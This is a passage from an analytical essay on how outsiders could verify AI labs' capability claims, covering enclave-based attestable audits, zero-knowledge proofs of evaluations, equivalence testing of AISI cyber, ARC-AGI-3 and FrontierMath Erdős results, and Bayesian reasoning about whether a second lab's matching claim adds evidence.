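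An outsider would also need a list of the tasks that the lab left out. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and it acknowledges that its usage figures cover most but not all agent use. If 500 of 1,000 tasks succeeded, 200 failed and 300 had unclear outcomes, the success rate would be 71% without the unclear tasks and 50% if they all failed. Logs also omit the tasks that researchers never gave to an agent because they expected it to fail. A rising success rate could mean that agents have improved or that people have learned what to ask them.

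Staffing and computing records help rule out other explanations. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. Because METR had seen the data, it could say with confidence that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration.

A comparison without the model is the hardest evidence to supply. A lab could list tasks, randomly assign half to researchers who may use agents and half to researchers who may not, and have graders mark the results without knowing which group produced them. OpenAI's figures instead track usage and success over a period when the staff, tools and tasks all changed. Researchers may refuse to go back to working without agents, and some projects may exist only because agents reduced the work involved. Randomly assigning an older or a newer model would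 be easier, but it would show only the difference between the two.

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing to such an inspection, but its readers saw little of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

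That argument is reasonable for hiding research methods but weaker for hiding benchmark scores, which matter a great deal here. Anthropic had trained models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and released none of them. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models. According to Zvi, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. So part of the case for acceleration depends on a few scores that no outsider can reproduce. A lab could in principle prove such scores without releasing the models.

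### Running the test in a sealed computer

One method uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter what happens inside. The method also uses remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement identifying the program running in the enclave. Anyone can check the signature remotely.

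*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) combined the two into a way for a lab and an auditor to run a test together when neither trusts the other. The lab wants to protect its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and the auditor wants to protect the test questions. The procedure relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

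1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and on the code that will mark the answers.
2. The enclave starts from a published program and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a file, but only the private key, which stays inside the enclave, can open it.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the public key and a fingerprint of the program, using a secret key that nobody can extract from the hardware.
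4. The lab and the auditor check the signature and make sure the program is the one they expected. The lab then sends its weights to the enclave in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the questions and marking code.
5. The enclave decrypts everything, computes the fingerprints and runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model or the marking code from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
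6. The enclave produces one overall score. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

If the lab swapped in another model, or the auditor changed the marking code after the regulator had approved it, the corresponding fingerprint would change. The public never sees the weights or the questions.

In a further stage, a user can send a prompt to an enclave and get back a signed reply that links the answer to the tested model and its score. Users of OpenAI's o3 could then have seen from the fingerprints that the released model was not the one that got the FrontierMath score in the company's demonstration.

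The pilot was small. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with about 8 billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. They ran it in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The enclave had no GPU, so they compressed the model by storing its weights in 4 bits each. They compared it with the same compressed model on ordinary processors and with a 16-bit version on a GPU:

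| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| 4 cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| 8 cores, no enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about a tenth, but it required renting a machine twice as large, which roughly doubled the cost. Going without a GPU was much more expensive. Schnabl and colleagues give the overhead in their introduction as 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but by their prices that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

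Anthropic reports 14 million output tokens for its algorithm on the exponential time hypothesis. Generating that many at the pilot's speed would take 88 days, even with the pilot's model, which is far smaller than Anthropic's. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times with GPUs that support enclaves. A run that normally costs $2,000 would then cost $10,000, which a large lab could easily afford for a major claim. The harder problem in 2025 was that enclave protection didn't extend across several GPUs, and a frontier model needs many.

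The procedure can prove that a lab made a compressed model from a particular original, but not that the two are equally capable. In the pilot, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower than the 16-bit one. Meta, which makes Llama, had reported 66.7% with five worked examples in each prompt. All three scores could be honest, since the test conditions differed. A signed result is useful partly because it specifies those conditions, which an ordinary announcement can leave vague.

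Everyone also has to trust the chip's maker. Researchers have found attacks on several kinds of enclave, and a lab that owns the machine can keep trying them for as long as it wants. Running the test on chips from several makers makes a false score harder to produce, because an attacker would have to break them all. But it also weakens secrecy, because breaking any one enclave would leak the weights or the questions.

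### Proving the calculation itself

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and the checker doesn't have to trust a chip. A lab could use one to prove that a model with a certain fingerprint produces certain answers to a given set of questions. South and colleagues proposed this for model evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024).

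The lab first publishes a fingerprint of its weights, which commits it to one model. It rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers, rounding the decimals. Then it runs the model on the questions and records every intermediate result. From that record it computes a short proof that every step follows from the one before and that the weights match the fingerprint. Anyone with the proof, fingerprint, questions and answers can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

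Random tests let a checker verify a computation with far less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a lab claims that multiplying matrix $A$ by matrix $B$ gives $C$, and each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Redoing the multiplication the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, $r$, and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes three million. If even one entry of $C$ is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, provided that the lab fixed $C$ before it knew $r$. Proof systems build on tests like this and add cryptography so that the checker never sees $A$.

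The lab bears the computational burden because it has to prove every step. A model with 8 billion weights does roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so 500 answers of 200 tokens each take about $8 \times 10^{14}$. Schnabl and colleagues describe South's method as "orders of magnitude slower" than theirs. If proving a calculation took 1,000 times as long as doing it (a figure chosen for illustration), proving the GPU's eight minutes of work on those answers would take nearly six days.

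A lab could reduce that work by proving only a sample of its answers. It would first publish all 500 answers, and the checker would pick 50 at random and ask for proofs of those. A lab that had faked 50 answers would get caught more than 99% of the time. One that had faked five would go undetected more often than not, but five answers could raise its score by only one percentage point.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the lab runs the model on its own machines, so it has to see the test questions. This can't help it in the first test, because it has already committed to its weights, but it could train its next model on the questions. An enclave keeps the questions hidden from the lab, so the auditor can use them again.

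### What a proven score leaves open

Both methods start when the lab submits its model, after much of what could go wrong has already happened. A model that saw the questions during training would get a high score and a valid signature. The strongest protection available is for the auditor to write new questions after the lab has published its fingerprint, but the auditor then has to show that they are as difficult as the old ones. This protection doesn't work for a famous open problem, because the auditor can't replace it with a new question.

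A lab also chooses which model to submit. If it wants to impress people, it will submit its best, so a signed score is good evidence that the lab can do at least that well. But a lab that had promised to slow down might leave out its strongest model. The signature can't show that the lab has nothing better, so an auditor would need the computing records to find out whether a large training run had produced a model that never appeared in the log.

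A lab could also gain a few points by running the test ten times and reporting only the highest score. In the pilot, the same compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on three set-ups, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to random variation in its answers. The public log would show the extra runs if every run reached it, but Schnabl and colleagues don't try to defend against someone blocking the enclave's connection. The log should therefore record the start of each run, so that a missing result is visible.

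Human help is the hardest to exclude. If the enclave has no outside connection, nobody can type a hint while the model is working. But a mathematician could have found the key idea the week before and put it in the prompt, or a lab could have trained the model on that mathematician's notes. Publishing the prompt would reveal a hint placed there, but checking whether the model was trained on the notes requires the training data, which labs guard almost as closely as the weights. An agent that needs the internet can't work in a sealed machine, so somebody outside would have to record everything that went in.

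The September claims are harder to verify because neither the intern nor the 26% is a score on a fixed test. Anthropic could run its rating model in an enclave on its own Slack messages and publish a signed result of 26% without revealing the messages. That would prove which model did the rating and which records it read. Outsiders would still need to check whether the records were complete and whether a person reading them would agree that Claude had led the work.

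## Deciding whether two labs have the same capability

Even a signed score from a sealed computer covers only one lab's model on one test. Two accurate scores may not support a joint claim that the labs have the same capability. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic could both report their research automation figures honestly, and there could still be no way to convert one figure into the other.

A usable definition has to include the test conditions. Two systems have the same capability if their success rates differ by less than a stated margin on the same tasks, with the same budget and the same harness. In symbols,

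$$|p_A - p_B| < \delta$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two success rates and $\delta$ is the margin. The rates are long-run rates, meaning the share of successes over a very large number of attempts. A published score is only an estimate of one.

The right margin for treating two models as equal depends on the purpose. An attacker who can try five times gets through at least once 83% of the time with a model that succeeds in 30% of attempts, and 92% of the time with one that succeeds in 40%. Somebody planning defences can treat those two models as the same. The gap between 90% and 99% is slightly smaller, but it matters to a company that leaves an agent to work unattended, because the weaker agent fails ten times as often. Testers should fix the margin before they see any scores, so that they can't choose one that gives the answer they want.

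### Equal scores on different tests

If lab A reports 70% on one benchmark and lab B reports 70% on another, the matching scores aren't evidence of equal capability unless we know how the benchmarks compare in difficulty.

An older model that has taken both benchmarks allows a rough comparison. If it scores 60% on A's benchmark and 30% on B's, then B's is probably harder and lab B's model is probably stronger. This is good enough for a loose ranking but much too imprecise to show that two models are within 10 points of each other, because the older model may be bad at the kind of task in B's benchmark.

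Two tests of the same skill can give very different numbers for one model. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level cyber tasks, which test specific skills in isolation, but finished a longer simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If Anthropic had published only the 73% and a rival with an identical model had published only the 30%, readers would have concluded that Anthropic was far ahead.

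### Ten attempts each at a simulated attack

AISI has run that longer simulation on models from both labs. A full attack on the simulated corporate network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, and each model got ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave the results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With the April result, that makes three scores:

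| Model | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate a rate from a few trials. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ attempts, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

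with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The limits are so far apart here because $n$ is only 10. GPT-5.5 might finish this attack one time in nine or three times in five.

A Fisher exact test compares two scores directly. The newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had 10 attempts each and finished 9 of the 20 between them. If the two models were equally good, the 9 successes would have fallen among the 20 attempts at random. There are 167,960 ways to place them, and 105,840 of those split the successes 5–4 one way or the other. The rest, about 37%, are at least as uneven as the observed 6–3 split. This is the p-value, and researchers usually want it below 5% before they call a difference real. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 30% and 60%.

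Around the time of GPT-5.5's release in April, Transformer described it as "similarly capable (if slightly worse)" at cyberattacks compared with Mythos. The results from these ten attempts fit that description, but they also fit GPT-5.5 being much worse. On this test, the gap between GPT-5.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview was the same size as the gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview, which come from the same lab.

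### Showing that two models are equal

The p-value of 0.37 is not evidence that the two models are equal, because a small test nearly always finds no significant difference. With three attempts per model, even 3 successes against none gives a p-value of 0.1, so no outcome could be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. A lab could therefore use a "no significant difference" result to claim it had caught up with a rival after running only a few attempts.

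An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. It starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least the margin, and the data have to rule that out. The usual version works like this:

1. Fix the margin, say 10 points.
2. Calculate the difference between the two scores and its standard error, $\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$.
3. Test whether the data rule out model A being 10 or more points better, allowing a 5% chance of error.
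4. Test in the same way whether they rule out model B being 10 or more points better.
5. Call the models equivalent only if both tests succeed.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10 points. (It is 90% because each side gets its own 5%.)

The April version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored 3 of 10. The standard error of the difference is about 20 points, which gives an interval from −34 to +34. The identical scores are therefore far from enough to show that the models have the same capability. The newer version's lead over GPT-5.5 has an interval from −5 to +65 points. These intervals use an approximation that is crude for ten attempts, but a more exact method would not bring them anywhere near ±10.

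To find out how large a test needs to be, suppose the two models are truly equal and each succeeds about half the time. The number of independent tasks per model is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.10^2} \approx 430$$

In the sample-size formula, 1.645 sets the chance of wrongly calling the models equivalent at 5%, and 1.28 gives an 80% chance of correctly finding equal models equivalent, since each of the two one-sided tests can then fail 10% of the time. The margin is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Because the formula squares the margin, halving it to 5 points quadruples the number of tasks needed. With ten attempts per model and a success rate of 30%, the test could be expected to show only that two equal models are within about 60 points of each other.

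At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 430 attempts could use 43 billion tokens for each model. Giving both models the same tasks makes the test much cheaper. If both solve a task, or both fail it, the task says nothing about which is better, so only the tasks on which they disagree add noise. In the formula, the share of those tasks replaces $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$:

| Margin | Different tasks for each model | Same tasks, models disagree on 30% | Same tasks, models disagree on 20% |
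|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 107 | 64 | 43 |
| 10 points | 428 | 257 | 171 |
| 5 points | 1,713 | 1,028 | 685 |

Rival models probably agree on most tasks, because what is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so testing them on the same tasks can realistically reduce the number needed. But a handful of shared tasks is still too few. OpenAI's and Google's systems agreed on all six problems of the 2025 olympiad, yet that result is consistent with them disagreeing on as many as 39% of similar problems.

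The tasks also have to be independent. If AISI ran the same simulated attack 430 times with each model, it would learn a lot about how the models perform on that network and little about how they perform on others. For example, the newer Mythos Preview finished AISI's second simulated network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

Sometimes two models tie because the test is too easy. AISI's separate set of shorter cyber tasks includes six that would take an expert eight hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth whenever AISI removed the cap. Their scores are nearly identical, but a much stronger model could not score higher than Mythos Preview. AISI keeps the cap low partly so that the tasks stay hard enough to be useful. A tie like this is still good evidence that both models can solve tasks this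 hard, which may be all a network defender needs to know.

AISI also found that recent models benefit the most from larger token limits. Two models that tie at 2.5 million tokens could therefore perform very differently at 100 million, so a claim of equality holds only for the token limit used in the test.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the meaning of "the same harness"

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people. For the human baseline, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and uses the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Anyone can play the public set of games, and the official leaderboard uses a semi-private set.

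On 24 July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 for Anthropic's model, the highest at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 7.8%. Five days later, OpenAI announced a score of 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Decoder covered the announcement under the headline *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 7.8% and 38.3% came from different sets of games as well as different settings. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the 38.3% came from the public games, where the model scored 13.3% in the official harness. OpenAI's settings therefore roughly tripled the score, rather than multiplying it by five. If they also tripled the leaderboard score of 7.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached about 22%, still below Opus 5's 30.2%. That is only a guess, because the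 settings might help more or less on other games. Opus 5's score may not be its best either, because ARC Prize had little time and tested it at only one reasoning level, High.

OpenAI blamed two features of the official harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. OpenAI trains its models with these settings and uses them in its own products. It argued that people comparing models should use them too, because they best match real use.

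ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and all the information needed to solve each game, but leaves the model to decide which notes to keep. ARC Prize chose this design because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage under these conditions, and because it values a consistent comparison between companies.

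François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, conceded part of OpenAI's point. He said general settings available to every paying customer are allowed, but a harness that is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format is not. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but said he could accept this if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

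OpenAI was right that a generic harness can favor some models over others. A harness that discards a model's earlier reasoning is a greater handicap for a model trained to rely on that reasoning. The Decoder also asked whether ARC Prize had accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the conditions in July were unequal even though both models ran under the same rules.

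ARC Prize's solution was to publish both kinds of result. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in the Standard harness and in a new Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction. These are some of the scores on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning level | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
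|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness scored 34 points higher than Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. It also cost less, because a model that retains its earlier reasoning doesn't have to repeat it.

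OpenAI said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had reached the top of the benchmark with 99.9%. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW itself published that comparison at launch. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch listed 98.6% rather than 99.9%. Astra scored 98.6% at the Max level in the Provider Adapter harness and 99.9% at High, so OpenAI may have switched to the better of two runs. The difference is tiny here, but on a benchmark with scores near 50%, reporting the best of six reasoning levels could easily add enough points to create or hide a gap between two labs.

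The fairest comparison between Astra and Opus 5 is 54.8% to 30.2%, their scores on the Standard harness at the reasoning level both companies call High. This comparison is imperfect because each company decides how much reasoning "High" means. But the 25-point gap is wide enough to support saying that in September OpenAI had a clear lead on these games when models had only their own notes to rely on.

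The lead may disappear in a harness that gives the models more support. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building AI agents, claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Opus 5 completed every level in its harness. Strands reported this result itself while promoting its software, and the result is comparable with the official 30.16% only if Strands used the same games. If it holds up, both models score near the maximum with enough software support, and a joint claim that the two labs can solve ARC-AGI-3 would be true of their models combined with that software. ARC Prize took a similar view of a third harness, in which Astra could write and run its own code. It treated the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and pointed out that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

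The definition of sameness must therefore specify what "the same harness" means. It can mean running identical code on both models, which compares the models alone, or applying an identical rule for choosing the harness, such as Chollet's rule that each company may use any general setting its customers can buy. The second meaning is better for most purposes, because customers and attackers will use a model with whatever memory features come with it. It also requires a cap on cost for both labs, or one could score higher by spending more. Comparing one lab's adapter score with another's Standard score fits neither meaning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two harnesses, so readers can avoid that mistake.

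### How the budget changes the number of solved problems

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath Erdős fixes the spending limit and the number of attempts in advance, details that labs usually leave out when they announce solved problems. Thomas Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems in his Erdős database that were still open in August 2026. He looked for ones that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time.

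Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and changes to the agent's set-up, and the total rose to 5. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list the cost of every successful attempt. Counting a conjecture as solved if at least one attempt succeeded within a given budget, the list works out as follows:

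| Budget per attempt | Conjectures Astra solved |
|---|---|
| $100 | 1 |
| $300 | 2 |
| $400 | 3 |
| $500 | 4 |
| $700 | 5 |

Astra solved two conjectures in Epoch's benchmark run, which cost about $20,000, and five when Epoch spent over $220,000. Epoch doesn't count the extra solutions towards Astra's score. If two labs had announced these results separately, most readers would assume that the lab with five had the better model. The number of attempts also affects the count. Astra solved two of the five conjectures every time, another in 2 of 4 attempts and the other two in 1 of 3 attempts each. With a generous budget and a single attempt at each, it would solve about three on average.

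Even a budget of $300 turned out to be ambiguous. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so the harness charged for its tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. In the same run, Astra disproved the oldest conjecture on the list, posed by Erdős in 1931. The real cost was $405, which was over the budget, and Epoch removed the result from the score.

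With the same token limit as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra solved three conjectures, and with the same money it solved two. Money is the better unit for anyone deciding which model to buy. The fairest basis for comparing two labs would be the computing each model used, but neither unit measures that. A token from one model can take far more computing than a token from another, and the labs keep those figures secret.

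Epoch could correct the score afterwards but not the model's behaviour. The agent had a tool that showed its remaining budget, and when Astra had really spent $300, the tool still showed about $140 left. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a model might have paced its work differently if it had seen the true figure.

A 10-point margin is too wide when both models fail almost every time. The 90% interval for Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 runs from about −1 to +9 points, which is inside that margin, so the two models would count as equivalent even though Astra solved two problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades and Fable 5.1 solved none. With so few successes, the margin has to be much smaller, or it has to be a ratio, such as "no more than twice as many solved".

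The difference between the two models isn't significant on an ordinary statistical test either. If two successes were randomly divided between two models with 68 attempts each, one model would get both about half the time.

The best way to settle the question would be to give Fable 5.1 more attempts at the two conjectures on which the models' results differed. Astra solved one in all six attempts and the other in all four, and each solution cost less than $300. If Fable 5.1 failed five more attempts at the first conjecture under the same set-up, chance would be a very poor explanation for the difference. Ten more attempts, split between the two conjectures, would cost at most $3,000. Rerunning the whole benchmark would cost about $20,000, and Epoch would learn much less about these two models.

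A score of zero is also hard to interpret because proofs must be formalised in Lean. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, and a later formal version took 1.2 million lines of code. A model that found a correct argument but couldn't formalise it for $300 would score zero, as would a model that made no progress, so two labs whose models both score zero could be far apart in mathematical ability.

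The number of independent tasks is probably also smaller than 68, because seven of the conjectures are about Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Bloom would be surprised if a single insight solved all seven, but it is possible, and it would add 10 points to a model's score.

Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month, which didn't follow the benchmark's limits, so the 17 isn't comparable with Astra's 2.

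Solved conjectures complicate later comparisons because future models may learn the published solutions in training. Epoch plans to leave out any conjecture solved before a model's training data ended and to compare all models on the rest. But this removes the conjectures that Astra solved. Astra's score on the 51 still open at the end of October is zero, so a rival could match it without solving any. To prove that it had matched Astra's September result, a lab would need a model whose training data ended before the solutions appeared. All the models that Epoch had tested by the end of October qualify, since the latest published cutoff among them is June 2026.

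## How much a second lab's claim adds

When two labs announce the same capability, the second lab's claim supports the first's only if the second lab would probably not have made it had the first been wrong. If a factory miscalibrated two thermometers in the same way, their agreement is no evidence that the reading is right.

### The odds after one claim and after two

Bayes' rule shows how much an announcement should change someone's mind. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that present methods can produce the capability, and let $E$ be an announcement. In odds form, the rule is

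$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the announcement is if $H$ is true with how probable it is if $H$ is false.

As an illustration, suppose the probability of $H$ starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a lab claims success with probability 0.8 if $H$ is true and 0.1 if it is false. Lab A's announcement has a likelihood ratio of 8, which moves the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. If lab B makes the same claim independently, the odds rise eightfold again, to 16 to 1, or 94%.

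Now suppose there is a one-in-two chance that whatever misled lab A also misleads lab B. If $H$ is false, B's claim has a probability of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$ once A has made its own. The likelihood ratio of B's claim falls from 8 to $0.8/0.55$, or about 1.5, and the probability of $H$ rises only from 67% to about 74%. The result depends heavily on that chance:

| Chance that A's error carries over to B | Probability of $H$ after both claims |
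|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 25% | 83% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 75% | 67% |

Even a 10% chance cuts the final odds almost in half, and at 75% lab B's claim adds less than one percentage point.

A lab's silence can also be evidence. If lab B had tried and announced nothing, the ratio would be $0.2/0.9$, and the probability of $H$ would drop from 67% to 31%. But outsiders seldom hear about failed attempts.

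### What lab B's success shows about lab A

If the labs are independent, lab B's result supports lab A's claim only by making it more likely that present methods can achieve the capability ($H$).

The 0.8 combines two cases. If $H$ is true, a lab succeeds and says so with probability 0.75, and exaggerates with probability 0.05. After A's announcement alone, the chance that A's claim is genuine is about 63%. An independent claim from B raises it to 88%. If outsiders then proved B's success beyond doubt, it would rise to 94%. Successes at other labs could not raise it further, because some labs exaggerate even when the capability exists.

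Testing lab A's own system is stronger evidence than a second lab's claim. If a system passes a sealed test 95% of the time when the claim about it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, a pass would raise the probability that A's claim is true from 63% to 97%, without any evidence from lab B.

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann studied a similar problem, in which nobody knows how reliable the witnesses are. In their basic model, a witness is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random. The figures above fit this model if each lab has a 70% chance of being reliable and an unreliable lab claims success one time in three.

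In that version, A's surprising announcement lowers the probability that A is reliable from 70% to 58%. An independent claim from B raises it to 82%, so agreement is evidence that the labs are reliable as well as evidence for $H$.

The model also covers the case where both labs use one grader, which is either sound or marks at random. The two claims then bring $H$ to 85% instead of 94%. Bovens and Hartmann found cases in which a second report from the same doubtful source is better evidence than a report from a separate one, because repeating an unlikely answer suggests that the source isn't guessing. This gives little reassurance about joint claims, because the flaws that labs share are mostly not random. A leaked benchmark, for example, pushes every model's score in the same direction.

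### How labs come to share a mistake

SWE-bench Verified is a good example of both a leak and a bad grader. It has 500 coding tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, and many labs train on those projects. A model has to fix a real problem in the code, and hidden tests check the result.

OpenAI reported on the leak in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for 15 turns, trying to draw out memorized details. All three had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. Given little more than a task's ID, Gemini reproduced the original fix, including the line numbers. The post gives examples rather than a rate, so it is unclear how much the leak inflated each lab's score.

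The grader was faulty as well. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. A model that couldn't solve any of those 82 honestly would get at most 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Two labs that scored near 80% may therefore have been close to the limit of the same faulty test rather than close in ability.

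The leak also makes the faulty tests more misleading, because a model that remembers the function's name passes a test that a better programmer fails. The Decoder noted that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to discredit the benchmark, since a contaminated test can make rivals look better. But OpenAI's evidence includes its own model, and anyone can compare the remembered text it published, which is only some of the total, with the original fixes.

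OpenAI recommended that labs report SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. According to OpenAI, frontier models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every lab switches to SWE-bench Pro, a flaw in it will affect all of their scores again.

An AI grader's mistakes can distort several labs' scores. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had models grade other models' answers and found that each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. When the grader and the other model make the same mistake, the grader accepts the wrong answer.

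A lab can also train its model on the outputs of a rival's, which can pass on the rival's mistakes along with its skills. Outsiders can sometimes see signs of a hidden link in the models' answers. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Chance can't plausibly explain that much agreement, but the pattern doesn't reveal what kind of link there was.

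Staff who change jobs carry methods with them, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Labs also build on published work, such as the transformer, the network design that Google researchers described in 2017. These links weaken the case for $H$ much less than a leak does. If lab B follows lab A's published recipe and then passes a test that A had no part in, B's success is a replication, which would be unlikely if the recipe didn't work.

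The kind of link between labs also matters to forecasters, because a published method is available to every lab, while one that an employee took from one lab to another may stay within those two.

Once lab A has announced, commercial pressure gives lab B a reason to lower its standards for making the same claim. If that increases the chance of a false claim from 0.1 to 0.3, B's announcement raises the probability of $H$ from 67% to 84% instead of 94%. But pressure can also prompt real work, as when a rumour about Anthropic set off OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, so a quick second claim isn't necessarily unfounded.

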